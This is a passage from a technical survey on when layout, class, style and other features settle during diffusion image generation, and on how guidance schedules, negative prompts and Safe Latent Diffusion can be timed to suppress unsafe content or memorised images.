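from   t = ln‖μ‖ + ln(2/ε)   down to   t = ln‖μ‖ − ln ln(1/(2ε²))
```

where ‖μ‖ is half the distance between the centres. The window sits near ln‖μ‖, and its width depends only on ε, not on the dimension or the distance. With ε = 0.1 the width is about 4.4, which means that e^t falls by a factor of 78. That is narrow compared with an unlimited range of noise levels, but the whole Stable Diffusion XL run described earlier covers a factor of only about 500. The bound is a guarantee, however, and the actual change can be quicker. In the worked example, the best possible guess from x is right 65% of the time at σ = 10, 83% at σ = 4 and 99.8% at σ = 1.

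Masked text diffusion can have much narrower windows. Li and colleagues consider two texts that differ in d positions, with each position masked independently. The texts are indistinguishable only if all d positions are masked, which happens with probability (share masked)^d. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the window runs from 99.9% masked to 95.5% masked, so the choice falls in the first few percent of the run. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a speciation time for a simple model of discrete data and reports that this time matches the point where generated trajectories divide.

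### Rare, nested and gradual alternatives

Unsafe content is usually much rarer than safe content. If only 1% of outputs in the worked example were unsafe, the log-odds would be 8x/(1 + σ²) − 4.6. A state at x = 4, the centre of the unsafe group, would reach even odds only once σ fell to 2.4. At σ = 10, its chance of being unsafe would be 1.4%. The theorem in *Blink of an eye* is also weaker for rare groups. If B has a probability of 1%, W is 99, and an error below 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.0014 instead of 0.06. Noisy samples from B must then be almost perfectly separate from the rest, which happens only at lower noise.

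Rarity also changes how a peak splits. Causin and Marta show that one peak divides symmetrically into two only if the data have an exact mirror symmetry. In general, a new peak appears beside the existing one, which stays in place. They found this for pairs of classes in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and could produce a symmetrical split only by making the data symmetrical. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) notes that new peaks may coexist with the intact original over a range of noise levels. In that range, a rare unsafe outcome could have its own peak while most runs remain near the safe one.

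A picture involves many choices, and some arise only after others, as when a person's clothing becomes a choice only once the picture contains a person. Li and Chen model this with a tree of groups within groups, and show that a diffusion model settles the branches in order, from the largest differences to the smallest. In one of their simulations, four clusters form two pairs, with 200 units between the members of a pair and almost 30,000 between the pairs. The run first commits to a pair and then, at much lower noise, to one of its members. *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (Marta and Causin, 2026) also reports several successive splits, for data on a sphere.

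Scene, person and clothing can therefore have separate windows. A safeguard that acts while the scene is still undecided will probably change the beach and may have no effect on nudity. The best time to act is after the scene and person have become stable but before the clothing has. This interval exists only if the choices involve differences of clearly different sizes. Otherwise their windows overlap, and no timing will affect one choice without the other. Li and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise shrinks all distances together, so a diffusion model tends to have fewer distinct levels than a language model, which can settle one choice after another along the text.

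Some features vary continuously instead of falling into separate groups. Li and Chen give the example of an orange car, which after moderate noising and regeneration should be more likely to come back red or yellow than purple. Their theorems require well-separated groups, so they do not cover such a continuum. The amount of exposed skin or blood in a picture is closer to the colour of a car than to a choice between cats and dogs. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments that add noise and regenerate, the probability that the class changes rises abruptly at a certain noise level, while low-level features change smoothly. For gradual features, a safeguard may have to act over a wide range of steps.

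### Leverage and direction

Guidance can still affect a run that has committed to a class other than the requested one. *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) shows that in high dimensions, guidance towards a class pushes runs into that class before speciation and has almost no effect afterwards, because the predictions with and without the class label become the same. This happens only for runs already in the requested class. In the worked example at σ = 1, guidance towards "safe" leaves a run at x = −4 practically unchanged, but shifts the predicted clean sample of a run at x = +4 by −4 for each unit of weight.

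So a late safeguard can still push strongly against an unsafe run, but the run has a long way to go to reach a safe outcome. At σ = 1, the density halfway between the two outcomes is 4% of its value at the peaks, and it falls further as the noise decreases. The network has seen few training examples in that region, so its predictions there are likely to be poor, and the run may end in a damaged picture instead of a safe one.

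Acting earlier avoids this problem but makes it harder to choose a direction. The worked example has only one axis, so the safe direction is obvious. In the space of 512 × 512 colour pictures, a random push typically has only about 1/900 of its length along any given axis. Causin and Marta show that, to first order, a small error in the network's output shifts the noise level of a split only through its component along the direction in which the alternatives separate. A safeguard is a deliberate change of the same kind, so one that points elsewhere will have little influence on the choice, though it can still alter other parts of the picture.

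None of these theorems gives the direction that separates nude from clothed figures, so an operator has to estimate it, for instance from the difference between the predictions with and without the word "nudity". At high noise, both predictions are averages over many scenes, so their difference may reflect bedrooms, beaches and skin-coloured areas more than nudity. The direction becomes more specific once the scene and the person have emerged, but by then a small push has less effect.

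## When layout, identity, style and texture are fixed in real models

The theory predicts that large differences separate before small ones, but it doesn't determine where a given feature falls on that scale. Researchers have investigated this in trained models by damaging finished pictures and letting the model repair them, comparing prediction errors, altering activations, and changing the prompt partway through a run.

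### Adding noise and regenerating

In the regeneration test, Li and Chen added noise to a finished picture, generated again from the noisy version, and compared the result with the original. If a feature reliably comes back, the noisy picture still contained enough information to recover it.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart ran this test in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024), using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, which is sorted into 1,000 classes, and a diffusion model that receives no class label. They passed each original and its regenerated version through an image classifier and compared the classifier's internal values layer by layer. The first layers respond to local details such as edges and spots, while the last layer scores the classes. As the noise increased, similarity in the first layers declined smoothly over the whole range,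 but similarity in the last layer dropped sharply at about the halfway point of the model's noise schedule.

Beyond the threshold, the first layers were the most similar. A leopard turned into a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and at another noise level into a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. A car turned into a sofa whose armrests kept the shape of the headlights. These results contradict the earlier view that strong noise leaves only large-scale features intact.

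Sclocchi and colleagues base their explanation on a model of data as a tree. A class determines a few parts, each part determines smaller parts, and so on down to the visible details. For such data, they could calculate the best possible denoising exactly. In a very deep tree, the chance of recovering the class drops abruptly at one noise level, while the chance of recovering a small part changes gradually. For example, a leopard's eye can remain after the picture has become a wolf, because the same eye fits both animals. An operator who adds noise to a flagged picture and regenerates it may therefore get a harmless subject that still contains pieces of the old one.

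*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) examined which parts of a picture change together. The researchers divided ImageNet pictures into 49 patches and described each with CLIP's image encoder. The patches changed in the largest connected blocks when the noise reached 60–70% of the schedule, near the point where the class changes. The falling spectrum of natural images cannot explain this peak, because in artificial data with a similar spectrum but no hierarchy of parts, the blocks kept growing until the noise was complete.

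The same test on a masked text diffusion model, using Wikipedia passages, gave a peak at about 60% masked, where changes were correlated over seven or eight tokens. This is compatible with the theorem described earlier, whose formula gives a window from about 99% to 56% masked for texts that differ in only eight positions. The theorem put the choice in the first few percent of the run for two texts that differ in 100 positions.

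### Measuring information about a feature

The regeneration test needs finished pictures and many reruns. Another approach tracks how much uncertainty about a feature remains at each noise level. For two equally likely alternatives, this uncertainty (entropy) is one bit when the noisy picture gives no clue which is correct, and zero when it fully determines which one is. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* estimates this entropy during generation. At each step, the method compares how well two predictions, made under different prompts or labels, account for the step just taken, and uses the result to update the odds.

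In a small ImageNet model, most classes settled in a similar range of intermediate noise levels, but "tiger shark" settled at higher noise and over a wider range, and "paintbrush" settled at much lower noise. Experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared the prompt "a wooden chair" with versions that added one attribute. Blue walls and a black-and-white look settled earlier than the presence of a cat or a window. The added words can change more of the picture than intended, so the comparisons do not isolate each attribute perfectly.

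Using guidance throughout the run also shifted the ImageNet model's decisions earlier, towards higher noise. The shift was largest for classes such as the tiger shark and very small for classes that settle late. A window measured without guidance may therefore be too late for a deployed system that uses it.

Entropy works for discrete alternatives. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, developed a measure that also handles features such as an outline. Let x be the clean picture, z the noisy one, y the feature, and γ = (α/σ)² the signal-to-noise ratio, which rises during generation. Let err(γ) be the average squared error of the best possible prediction of x from z, and err_y(γ) the same error when the predictor also knows y. A known identity links these errors to mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

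```
d/dγ  I(x; z)      =  ½ · err(γ)
d/dγ  I(x; z | y)  =  ½ · err_y(γ)
```

The second line is the first applied to pictures whose feature is already known. Since y influences the noisy picture only through the clean one, the information that z carries about y is

```
I(y; z)  =  I(x; z) − I(x; z | y)
```

Taking the rate of change of both sides gives the feature information density:

```
density(γ)  =  d/dγ I(y; z)  =  ½ · [ err(γ) − err_y(γ) ]
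```

A feature forms in the image at the noise levels where knowing it in advance would most improve the prediction. Multiplying the density by γ gives the information gained per unit of log γ, which makes high and low noise levels easier to compare.

In the toy case with two images, −1 and +1, let y be the label for which image x is. Knowing y determines x, so err_y is zero and only the ordinary error remains. Per unit of log γ, the density is 0.005 at σ = 10, about 0.22 at σ = 1 and below 0.01 at σ = 0.3. At high noise, knowing y would greatly help predict x, but a small reduction in noise reveals almost nothing about y. At low noise, y is already clear from z. The curve is highest near σ = 0.8, shortly after the two peaks of the probability density separate at σ = 1.

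Related features share information. For example, a dog's outline already reveals a good deal about its class. Pan and colleagues therefore added features one at a time and measured only what each contributed beyond the previous ones. They started with the class, then added the object's outline (a mask of the pixels it covers), then the edges inside that outline. The pictures came from 485 ImageNet classes for which an automatic tool could reliably find the outline.

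They compared models that generate pixels with models that generate three kinds of compressed representation. One of these consists of features from DINOv2, a vision model that learned to describe images without labels. There the order was class, outline, edges:

| Feature | Peak, log γ | Noise relative to image, σ/α | Share of an evenly spaced flow run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | −3.75 | 6.5 | 13% |
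| Outline | −2.75 | 4.0 | 20% |
| Edges | −1.75 | 2.4 | 29% |

In pixel space, the outline entered before the class and contributed more information. A latent trained to agree with a vision model gave an intermediate result: the class entered first, but the outline and edges overlapped. This is probably because training a vision model to recognise content makes its features differ strongly between classes, whereas pixels vary more with the shape and position of a large object.

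The measurement has two weaknesses. First, the errors come from trained networks rather than ideal predictors, and Pan and colleagues report that starting from a pretrained model or from scratch can lead to different conclusions. A smaller network on the DINOv2 features gave peaks of −5.00, −3.50 and −2.00 after 20 rounds of training and reached the values in the table after 60. Second, the attribution depends on the order in which the features are added. When outline was added before class, the peaks for class and outline moved to −4.00 and −3.25, which are closer together but still in the same order. The result for DINOv2 features therefore looks fairly solid.

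### Changing concepts inside the network

A noisy picture can contain information about a feature while the feature is still easy to change, so researchers have to intervene during a run to learn what can be changed. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) intervened in Stable Diffusion 1.4 using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations at each position in the image as a combination of a few concepts (here at most 20 out of 5,120). They trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps, and labelled each concept with the objects that usually appeared in the finished picture where the concept had been active.

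With these labels they could predict where the objects in a prompt would appear. They scored each prediction by dividing its overlap with the object in the finished picture by the total area the two covered. At the first step, the average score was about 0.26, although the predicted clean sample showed nothing recognisable. The score rose until the middle of the run and then levelled off. A score of 0.26 is hard to judge alone, because a prediction covering the entire picture would score the fraction of the picture that the object fills. Still, some information about layout should be available at the first step, because the sampler was deterministic.

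Tinaz and colleagues then edited the concepts in three stages: early (the first 40% of the run), middle (the next 40%) and late (the last 20%). To change the layout, they strengthened an object's concepts in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere. They counted the edit as a success if the object's centre ended up in the chosen quarter. To change the style, they strengthened a concept such as "cartoon" or "painting" everywhere. They counted this edit as a success if the picture's CLIP similarity to the concept increased at all.

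| Stage | Layout edits that succeeded | Style edits that succeeded | Average gain in similarity to the style | LPIPS distance between pictures before and after style edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

The object would land in the right quarter 25% of the time by chance, so the late layout edits had no effect and the middle ones had little. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the target style. Late style edits have a decent success rate only because the test accepts any increase, however small. Their gain and LPIPS distance are both low, and Tinaz and colleagues saw only minor texture changes.

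The strength setting for layout edits varied by stage, from 4,000 in the early stage to 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late one. A stronger edit in the middle stage might have moved more objects, although the edits there were already distorting the pictures. It is also unclear whether early style edits failed because style cannot be influenced at that point or because the autoencoder had no clean direction for it. Concepts from the first step were less distinct from one another than later ones, with an average similarity of 0.43 compared with 0.34 at the last step, which may have made a clean direction harder to find.

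### Editing pictures partway through

People who edit images and people who build safeguards have much the same aim, which is to change one thing and keep the rest. From the beginning, image-editing tools have included a setting for when during generation the edit acts.

In *SDEdit*, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) in effect applied the regeneration test to a picture that a user had painted over. The user draws coarse coloured strokes, the program adds noise, and the model turns the result into a realistic image. The main setting is the starting point t₀, where 0 returns the strokes unchanged and 1 ignores them. A higher t₀ makes the output more realistic but less faithful to the drawing. Values from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable drawings, but a blank white page needed more noise because no realistic picture lies close to it. Meng and colleagues suggest finding t₀ by showing the user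 a result, asking whether it should be more faithful or more realistic, and halving the range after each answer.

SDEdit adds noise to the whole picture, so it has no built-in way to keep a background while replacing an object, though a user can mask regions to protect them. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) describes a more selective method. In Stable Diffusion and similar models, cross-attention maps record how strongly each word of the prompt affects each region, and they largely determine the layout. The method runs the original and edited prompts side by side and copies the original's maps into the edited run. The user can stop the copying after a chosen step, and stopping earlier preserves less of the original geometry but lets the new object take its own shape. The survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) lists three uses of the technique: replacing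 a word, adding a phrase, and strengthening or weakening a word's effect.

Many newer generators are transformers and flow models, and editing methods have adapted the idea to them. *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2026) works with FLUX.1-dev. It first runs the generator backwards to find starting noise that reproduces a given photograph, then runs it forwards with a new prompt while mixing in stored attention values from the original. Earlier methods mixed these in at full strength for a fixed number of steps and then stopped, which can leave seams and colour shifts. *AdaEdit* reduces the original's share gradually. With the default settings in a 15-step run, that share is 87% at the first step, then 81%, 66%, 39%, 16% and 5%, and zero from the seventh step on.

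On 700 test images, the LPIPS distance from the original fell from 0.296 with the comparison method to 0.270 with theirs, while the match to the new prompt declined slightly (CLIP similarity fell from 0.262 to 0.259). Their method also perturbs the starting noise differently, so the fading schedule may not be the only cause of the improvement. Still, anchoring the layout in the first six of 15 steps and letting the new prompt guide the rest fits what Tinaz and colleagues found in an older model.

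Controlling an edit by timing is too coarse in very fast generators. FLUX.1-schnell uses only four steps, and copying the original image's attention throughout a single step can make the output almost identical to the original. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) instead describes copying within only the first 38 blocks of the network, so that depth in the network, rather than timing, controls the edit's strength.

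Prompt switching needs no access to the network's internals. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025), Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues start a run with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and change it at a chosen step to "a realistic photo of an old person". They then ask a vision-language model whether the finished picture shows an old person. They repeat this for every step and 100 starting noises, discarding any noise that produces an old person without the switch. They test about 800 concept descriptions across five generators.

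Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter the prompt early. Age and gender could wait until the middle, and accessories usually longest of all. For accessories, the latest useful switch came at these points:

| Generator | 70% of switches succeed | 50% of switches succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42% of the run | 54% of the run |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 47% of the run | 59% of the run |
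| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (a flow model) | 38% of the run | 47% of the run |

In flow models, concepts generally settled earlier in the run and more abruptly. A safeguard moved from Stable Diffusion XL to a flow model may therefore act too late unless the operator adjusts its active window.

In the same experiment, Sammani and colleagues measured how much of the original picture the edits preserved. They made 1,760 edits with Stable Diffusion XL, choosing the step at which to switch the prompt by its chance of success. When they moved the switch from a late step with a 30% chance to an early one with a 90% chance, the CLIP similarity between the original and edited pictures fell from 0.93 to 0.77, while the agreement between the change in the picture and the change in the prompt nearly doubled, from 0.10 to 0.20. At the 50% point, switching the prompt beat a version of Prompt-to-Prompt and a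 newer method for flow models on both measures. Sammani and colleagues recommend switching at a step with a 50% to 70% chance, where most edits succeed and most of the picture remains.

A safeguard usually has to remove a concept, which is harder than adding one. Sammani and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with the concept in the prompt and then dropping it. Deletion stopped working considerably earlier in the run than insertion. In the deletion test, the prompt had steered the run toward the concept from the first step, whereas the insertion test started from a neutral prompt. They treat the deletion results as secondary because these vary more between concepts and models. The test also only drops the concept from the prompt and does not steer away from it, as a negative prompt would, so the results don't set a limit on how late active safeguards can work.

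### Whether meaning comes first

In diffusion models, features that cover much of the picture tend to settle before features confined to a small part of it. Meaning settles before appearance when it depends on those widespread features. This pattern holds more reliably than the popular account that models always settle meaning first, which the measurements support only partly. The class enters before the outline in DINOv2 features, but after it in pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a black-and-white look, which is unrelated to the subject, is settled before the presence of a cat. Regenerated pictures can also keep the original's eyes while no longer showing its class.

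The studies seem to disagree most clearly about style. Sammani and colleagues found that it must enter the prompt early, while Tinaz and colleagues could change it only in the middle of the run. This is partly because the interventions last for different lengths of time. A prompt that names a style from an early step onward keeps acting through the middle of the run, whereas an early edit to the activations ends with the early stage. The studies also measure success differently. One measure requires a vision-language model to recognise the picture as a painting, while the other is CLIP similarity, which a few brushstroke-like textures can raise slightly. An operator should therefore start a lasting intervention early, and should not expect a short early one to set the style.

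Percentages don't give a common timetable either. One ImageNet model can no longer recover the class at the noise level halfway through its schedule, while in DINOv2 features the class becomes visible fastest when a flow run is 13% complete. These figures measure different things and come from different schedules and representations.

All of these curves are averages, so they can hide differences between individual runs. Suppose a feature becomes fixed at 30% completion in half of all runs and at 60% in the other half. Between those points, the average shows the feature as half settled, although it isn't half settled in any single run. A safeguard timed for the midpoint, 45%, would act too late in half the runs and earlier than necessary in the rest.

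Some of this variation comes from context, because concepts that fit the scene can appear later. Sammani and colleagues found that a cat can appear later than a horse in a living-room scene, and a baby can appear later in a playground than at a bus stop. Medical scrubs can appear later in a hospital than on a street, and the reverse is true of a suit. These experiments tracked harmless concepts, but if nudity follows the same pattern, it could still appear in a bedroom scene at a step when it would no longer appear in an office. A window measured on office scenes would then end too early for the prompts that matter most, such as those for bedroom scenes.

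## When prompt guidance and negative prompts help or harm

Most image generators apply guidance with the same weight at every step, although the features it acts on settle at different times. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that guidance towards the prompt does harm in the early, high-noise steps, helps in the middle and does almost nothing at the end. A negative prompt uses the same formula, with unwanted text in place of the empty prompt, so this finding matters for safeguards too.

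### A lost peak

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first demonstrated the harm on one-dimensional data, where they could calculate the ideal predictions and so rule out network errors. The requested class had two peaks. With a guidance weight of 6 at every step, almost all samples ended in one peak. Switching guidance off at high noise restored both peaks, while switching it off at low noise made little difference.

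A similar case with round numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose that the data as a whole average 0, and that the requested class has two equally common peaks, at 0.5 and 1.5. At very high noise, the predicted clean sample is close to a plain average, which is 0 without the prompt and 1 with it. A weight of 6 gives

```
D_guided = 0 + 6 · (1 − 0) = 6
```

This is four times as far out as the farther peak. The run moves toward a region with no data, then comes back from that side as the noise falls and reaches the peak at 1.5 first. Without guidance, half the runs would have ended at 0.5.

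In real image models, strong guidance at high noise reduces the results to a few "template images" per prompt. Restricting it to a middle interval improved FID in all three models that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels:

| Model | FID, guidance at every step (best weight) | FID, guidance in an interval (best weight) | Noise levels with guidance on |
|---|---|---|---|
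| EDM2-S | 2.23 (1.4) | 1.68 (2.1) | 2.90 to 0.28 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 (1.2) | 1.40 (2.0) | 1.61 to 0.19 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 (1.5) | 2.40 (2.5) | 1.02 to 0.34 |

For EDM2-XXL, the guidance interval covers only 6 of 32 steps. The gain came mainly from greater variety, and the interval also allowed a higher guidance weight. However, the best interval depended on the measure. When the same kind of distance as FID was computed from DINOv2 features, the best interval for EDM2-XXL moved to noise levels from 5.00 to 0.60, so guidance at some steps worsens FID but improves the DINOv2 measure.

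Trials that switched guidance on or off at only one step consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that the harm builds up over consecutive steps. An operator looking for the best window for a safeguard should therefore test whole intervals of steps.

### Disagreement about the first steps

Several later analyses agree that early guidance is harmful. *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025) explains that at high noise, the guidance term points roughly from the average of all images to the average of the requested ones. It describes training without guidance in the first 30% of the time scale to preserve variety. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) reports measurements showing that the main directions in which predictions with and without the prompt vary are badly misaligned at high noise, but agree in the interval where guidance helps. *Stage-wise Dynamics of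 Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) recommends weak guidance at both ends and strong guidance in the middle, because too much at the end makes fine details similar across images. The problem extends beyond images. *Theory-Informed Improvements to Classifier-Free Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models* reports that strong guidance also lowers quality in masked diffusion while most of the input is still masked.

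Early guidance looks less harmful in the high-dimensional theory of Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues. In their theory, guidance pushes a run into the requested class before the class is settled, then stops having an effect. Variation within the class forms afterwards, so guidance doesn't reduce it. In their two-dimensional simulation, guided samples overshot the centre of the class and lay too close together, but in 200 dimensions both errors almost disappeared. However, their calculations treat each class as a single bell curve, so they can't show whether guidance would remove one of several peaks within a class. They also derive an overshoot for large but finite dimensions, and they accept that real guided models produce less varied images.

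Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, recommend strong guidance at the start and weak guidance at the end. Their concern is that guidance can push samples away from anything the model would generate by itself, and they prove that one source of this error grows sharply as the noise approaches zero. With t running from 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end, their weight is

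```
w(t) = max( w_min , w_ref · (1 − t)^γ )
```

where w_ref is the usual weight, w_min is a lower limit and γ sets how quickly the weight falls. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, FID fell from 35.8 to 32.1 at the best weight and from 62.7 to 54.6 at a very high one. Their method also weakens one component of the guidance at every step, so the schedule isn't responsible for the whole gain. The four methods in their main comparison did not include guidance restricted to a middle interval. The result is good evidence for reducing guidance late, but it says little about whether the first steps need it.

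Better evidence for early guidance comes from experiments that check whether the requested content appears:

- In the model of *Semantic Detour Flow* (2026), guidance during the first 5% of the time scale corrected 60% of the pictures that a classifier had assigned to the wrong class. Guidance throughout corrected 76%, and guidance in the last 90% corrected 32%. This model settles meaning first by design, which favours early guidance.
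- *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reports that switching guidance off after 12 of 20 steps hardly changed the results, while switching it off after 6 weakened them.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. FID penalises a loss of variety, whereas a test for requested objects does not. In an example from *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025), guidance was applied only in a middle interval, and two of four pictures prompted with a zebra and a bed had no bed. But early guidance can keep a mistake in the picture. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), weaker early guidance let the model drop an unwanted fifth cup that had begun to form.

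When guidance helps also depends on where its signal comes from. *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (2025) describes a signal from inside the network that helps at high and middle noise and is unnecessary at low noise. A safeguard with a better signal than the difference between two prompts may therefore work earlier than the ImageNet results suggest.

Whichever schedule is best, a constant guidance weight has little theoretical support. According to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026), a constant weight can be suboptimal because the noise schedule also affects how much each step contributes. *C^2FG* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how far the predictions with and without the prompt can differ at each step, and also concludes that the weight should change during the run.

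### Guidance and memorised images

Image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, which can infringe copyright or reveal private information. Withholding guidance at first can prevent this. For a memorised prompt, every starting noise leads to much the same picture, and Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* that guidance drives the run to that picture. They call the set of states from which guidance leads to the memorised picture an attraction basin. A run without guidance leaves the basin after a while, and applying guidance from then on produces a new picture that still fits the prompt.

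The change can be abrupt. In one 50-step example, switching guidance on about 22% of the way through produced the memorised picture, but switching it on one step later produced a different one. The exit is also measurable. For memorised prompts, the predictions with and without the prompt differ greatly at first, then suddenly move closer together. If guidance is on from the start, the difference stays large throughout.

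In a model that Jain and colleagues retrained on 10,000 images, all runs left the basin about halfway through. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the exit point varied with the prompt and the starting noise, and was about 20% of the way through the run in one example and 35% in another. Their method therefore tracks the difference between the two predictions and turns guidance on after its first local minimum. A variant called opposite guidance starts with a negative weight, which pushes the run out of the basin sooner and leaves more steps for normal guidance.

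The table gives results for two cases. Similarity is the score from a copy-detection network, where a value above 0.5 suggests a copy. The 95th percentile shows how close the worst outputs come to a training image.

| Model and method | Similarity, 95th percentile | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 retrained on 10,000 images, guidance throughout | 0.65 | 0.303 | 16.8 |
| Same model, no guidance in the first half | 0.29 | 0.298 | 19.8 |
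| Same model, opposite guidance first | 0.38 | 0.302 | 15.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 500 memorised prompts, guidance throughout | 0.93 | 0.314 | 155 |
| Same model, opposite guidance first | 0.87 | 0.287 | 155 |

The method worked well on the retrained model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut average similarity from 0.55 to 0.26, but the worst cases were still close copies. A competing method that weakens attention to trigger words reduced the 95th-percentile similarity to 0.67.

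Only memorised prompts have such an exit point, so the system first has to recognise them. It can do this at the first step, when the difference between the predictions is already unusually large. If the system waits too long, the picture resembles one generated without any prompt.

This success doesn't carry over directly to nudity or violence. A memorised picture is a single image, so a run that avoids it will usually produce something acceptable. But an unsafe concept covers many pictures, and the prompt may describe it, so delayed guidance can still steer the run towards one of them.

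### Why negative prompts act late

A negative prompt is meant to suppress content that may not exist yet. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences by recording cross-attention maps at each step of 30-step runs in Stable Diffusion 2. The word "glasses" acted on a woman's face within the first four steps when it was part of the ordinary prompt, but only at the eighth step when it was the negative prompt.

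The delay follows from the guidance formula. The network makes its two predictions separately, and they interact only when the sampler subtracts one from the other. The network makes the prediction for "glasses" without using the prompt, which asks for a woman, so it can't place the glasses correctly until a face has begun to appear.

To measure the delay, Ban and colleagues divided the attention strength of the negative word (such as "glasses") by that of the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt (such as "woman"). They used 10 pairs of prompts and 10 starting noises. For nouns, the ratio peaked at about step 5 and then declined, presumably because the object was disappearing. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off at about step 10, because a quality needs an object to belong to.

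One explanation for how negative prompts remove objects is cancellation. The negative prompt generates the same object in the same place, and the subtraction erases it. If so, a negative prompt that finds the right place too late should fail, and the examples given for it fit this. In a successful removal, attention for "potted plant" reached the plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed one, it reached the plant only at step 8, when the plant was almost complete, and the negative prompt changed little except fine detail. These few attention maps are compatible with cancellation, but some plants may be harder to remove because they form sooner.

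### Creating the object by forbidding it

A negative prompt used only at the start of generation can produce what it was meant to exclude, an effect Ban and colleagues call reverse activation. In one example, the ordinary prompt gave a picture without glasses. Adding "glasses" as a negative prompt for the first three steps, then removing it, produced a person with glasses.

In their explanation, subtracting an object's pattern from a plain background leaves an imprint in the object's shape, just as adding it would. The network then treats the imprint as the start of an object and begins to fill it in. The subtraction keeps cancelling this while the negative prompt is on, but once the prompt is removed, nothing counteracts the network's tendency to complete the object.

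Ban and colleagues confirmed the first part with five pairs of prompts and 10 starting noises each. An active negative prompt made the prediction for the ordinary prompt point more towards the forbidden object. The evidence for the second part is weaker. They found that the predicted noise is very similar from one step to the next, with similarities up to 99.5%. But most of what the network predicts early in a run is the random noise still in the picture, which hardly changes between steps, so the similarity would be high in any case.

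The paper doesn't report how often reverse activation occurs, and its tests used everyday objects such as backpacks and ceiling fans, not unsafe content. Still, an operator who wants to use a text-based safeguard only in the first few steps should check for reverse activation.

Ban and colleagues then looked for the best starting point by counting how many consecutive steps the negative prompt needed to remove an object. In one typical case, it needed about 10 steps when it started at step 1, but only about 4 when it started at step 6. After step 11, it no longer worked. They chose steps 5 to 15 and compared this window with using the negative prompt throughout. The test used 1,000 captions from each of six collections, with five starting noises per caption.

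| Judge | Objects removed, all 30 steps | Objects removed, steps 5–15 | Comparisons in which the window stayed closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, a vision-language model | 63% | 54% | 83% |
| People | 80% | 65% | 88% |

(The original table's caption assigns the two removal rates the other way round, but the ratios reported beside them fit only this reading.) Keeping the background may justify a lower removal rate when someone is editing a picture, but a drop of 9 to 15 percentage points is serious for a safeguard, because each failure leaves the unwanted content in the picture.

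### Safe Latent Diffusion and its warm-up

Safe Latent Diffusion was designed for unsafe content from the outset. The full version of its rule, in terms of predicted noise ε, is

```
ε_guided = ε(z) + w · ( ε(z | prompt) − ε(z) − γ )

γ = μ · ( ε(z | unsafe) − ε(z) ) + s_m · ν

μ = min( 1, s · |ε(z | prompt) − ε(z | unsafe)| )
        where ε(z | prompt) − ε(z | unsafe) < λ
μ = 0   elsewhere
```

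The unsafe text is a list of 20 terms, including "violence", "nudity" and "weapons". The threshold λ determines which elements of the latent the method corrects, and the scale s determines how quickly the correction reaches its maximum. (The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but the accompanying text describes an upper limit.) The momentum ν is a running average of earlier corrections, and s_m is its weight. Momentum strengthens the correction wherever its direction has stayed the same for several steps.

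During the warm-up, the sampler sets the safety guidance term γ to zero, but the momentum term ν continues to accumulate, so the safeguard switches on with a stronger push against unsafe content that formed while it was off. Schramowski and colleagues recommend a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps in a run of about 50, and never more than half the run. They proposed four settings and tested them on the I2P prompts. They measured image quality (FID) on harmless COCO captions.

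| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale s | Threshold λ | Momentum s_m | Inappropriate images on I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.3 |
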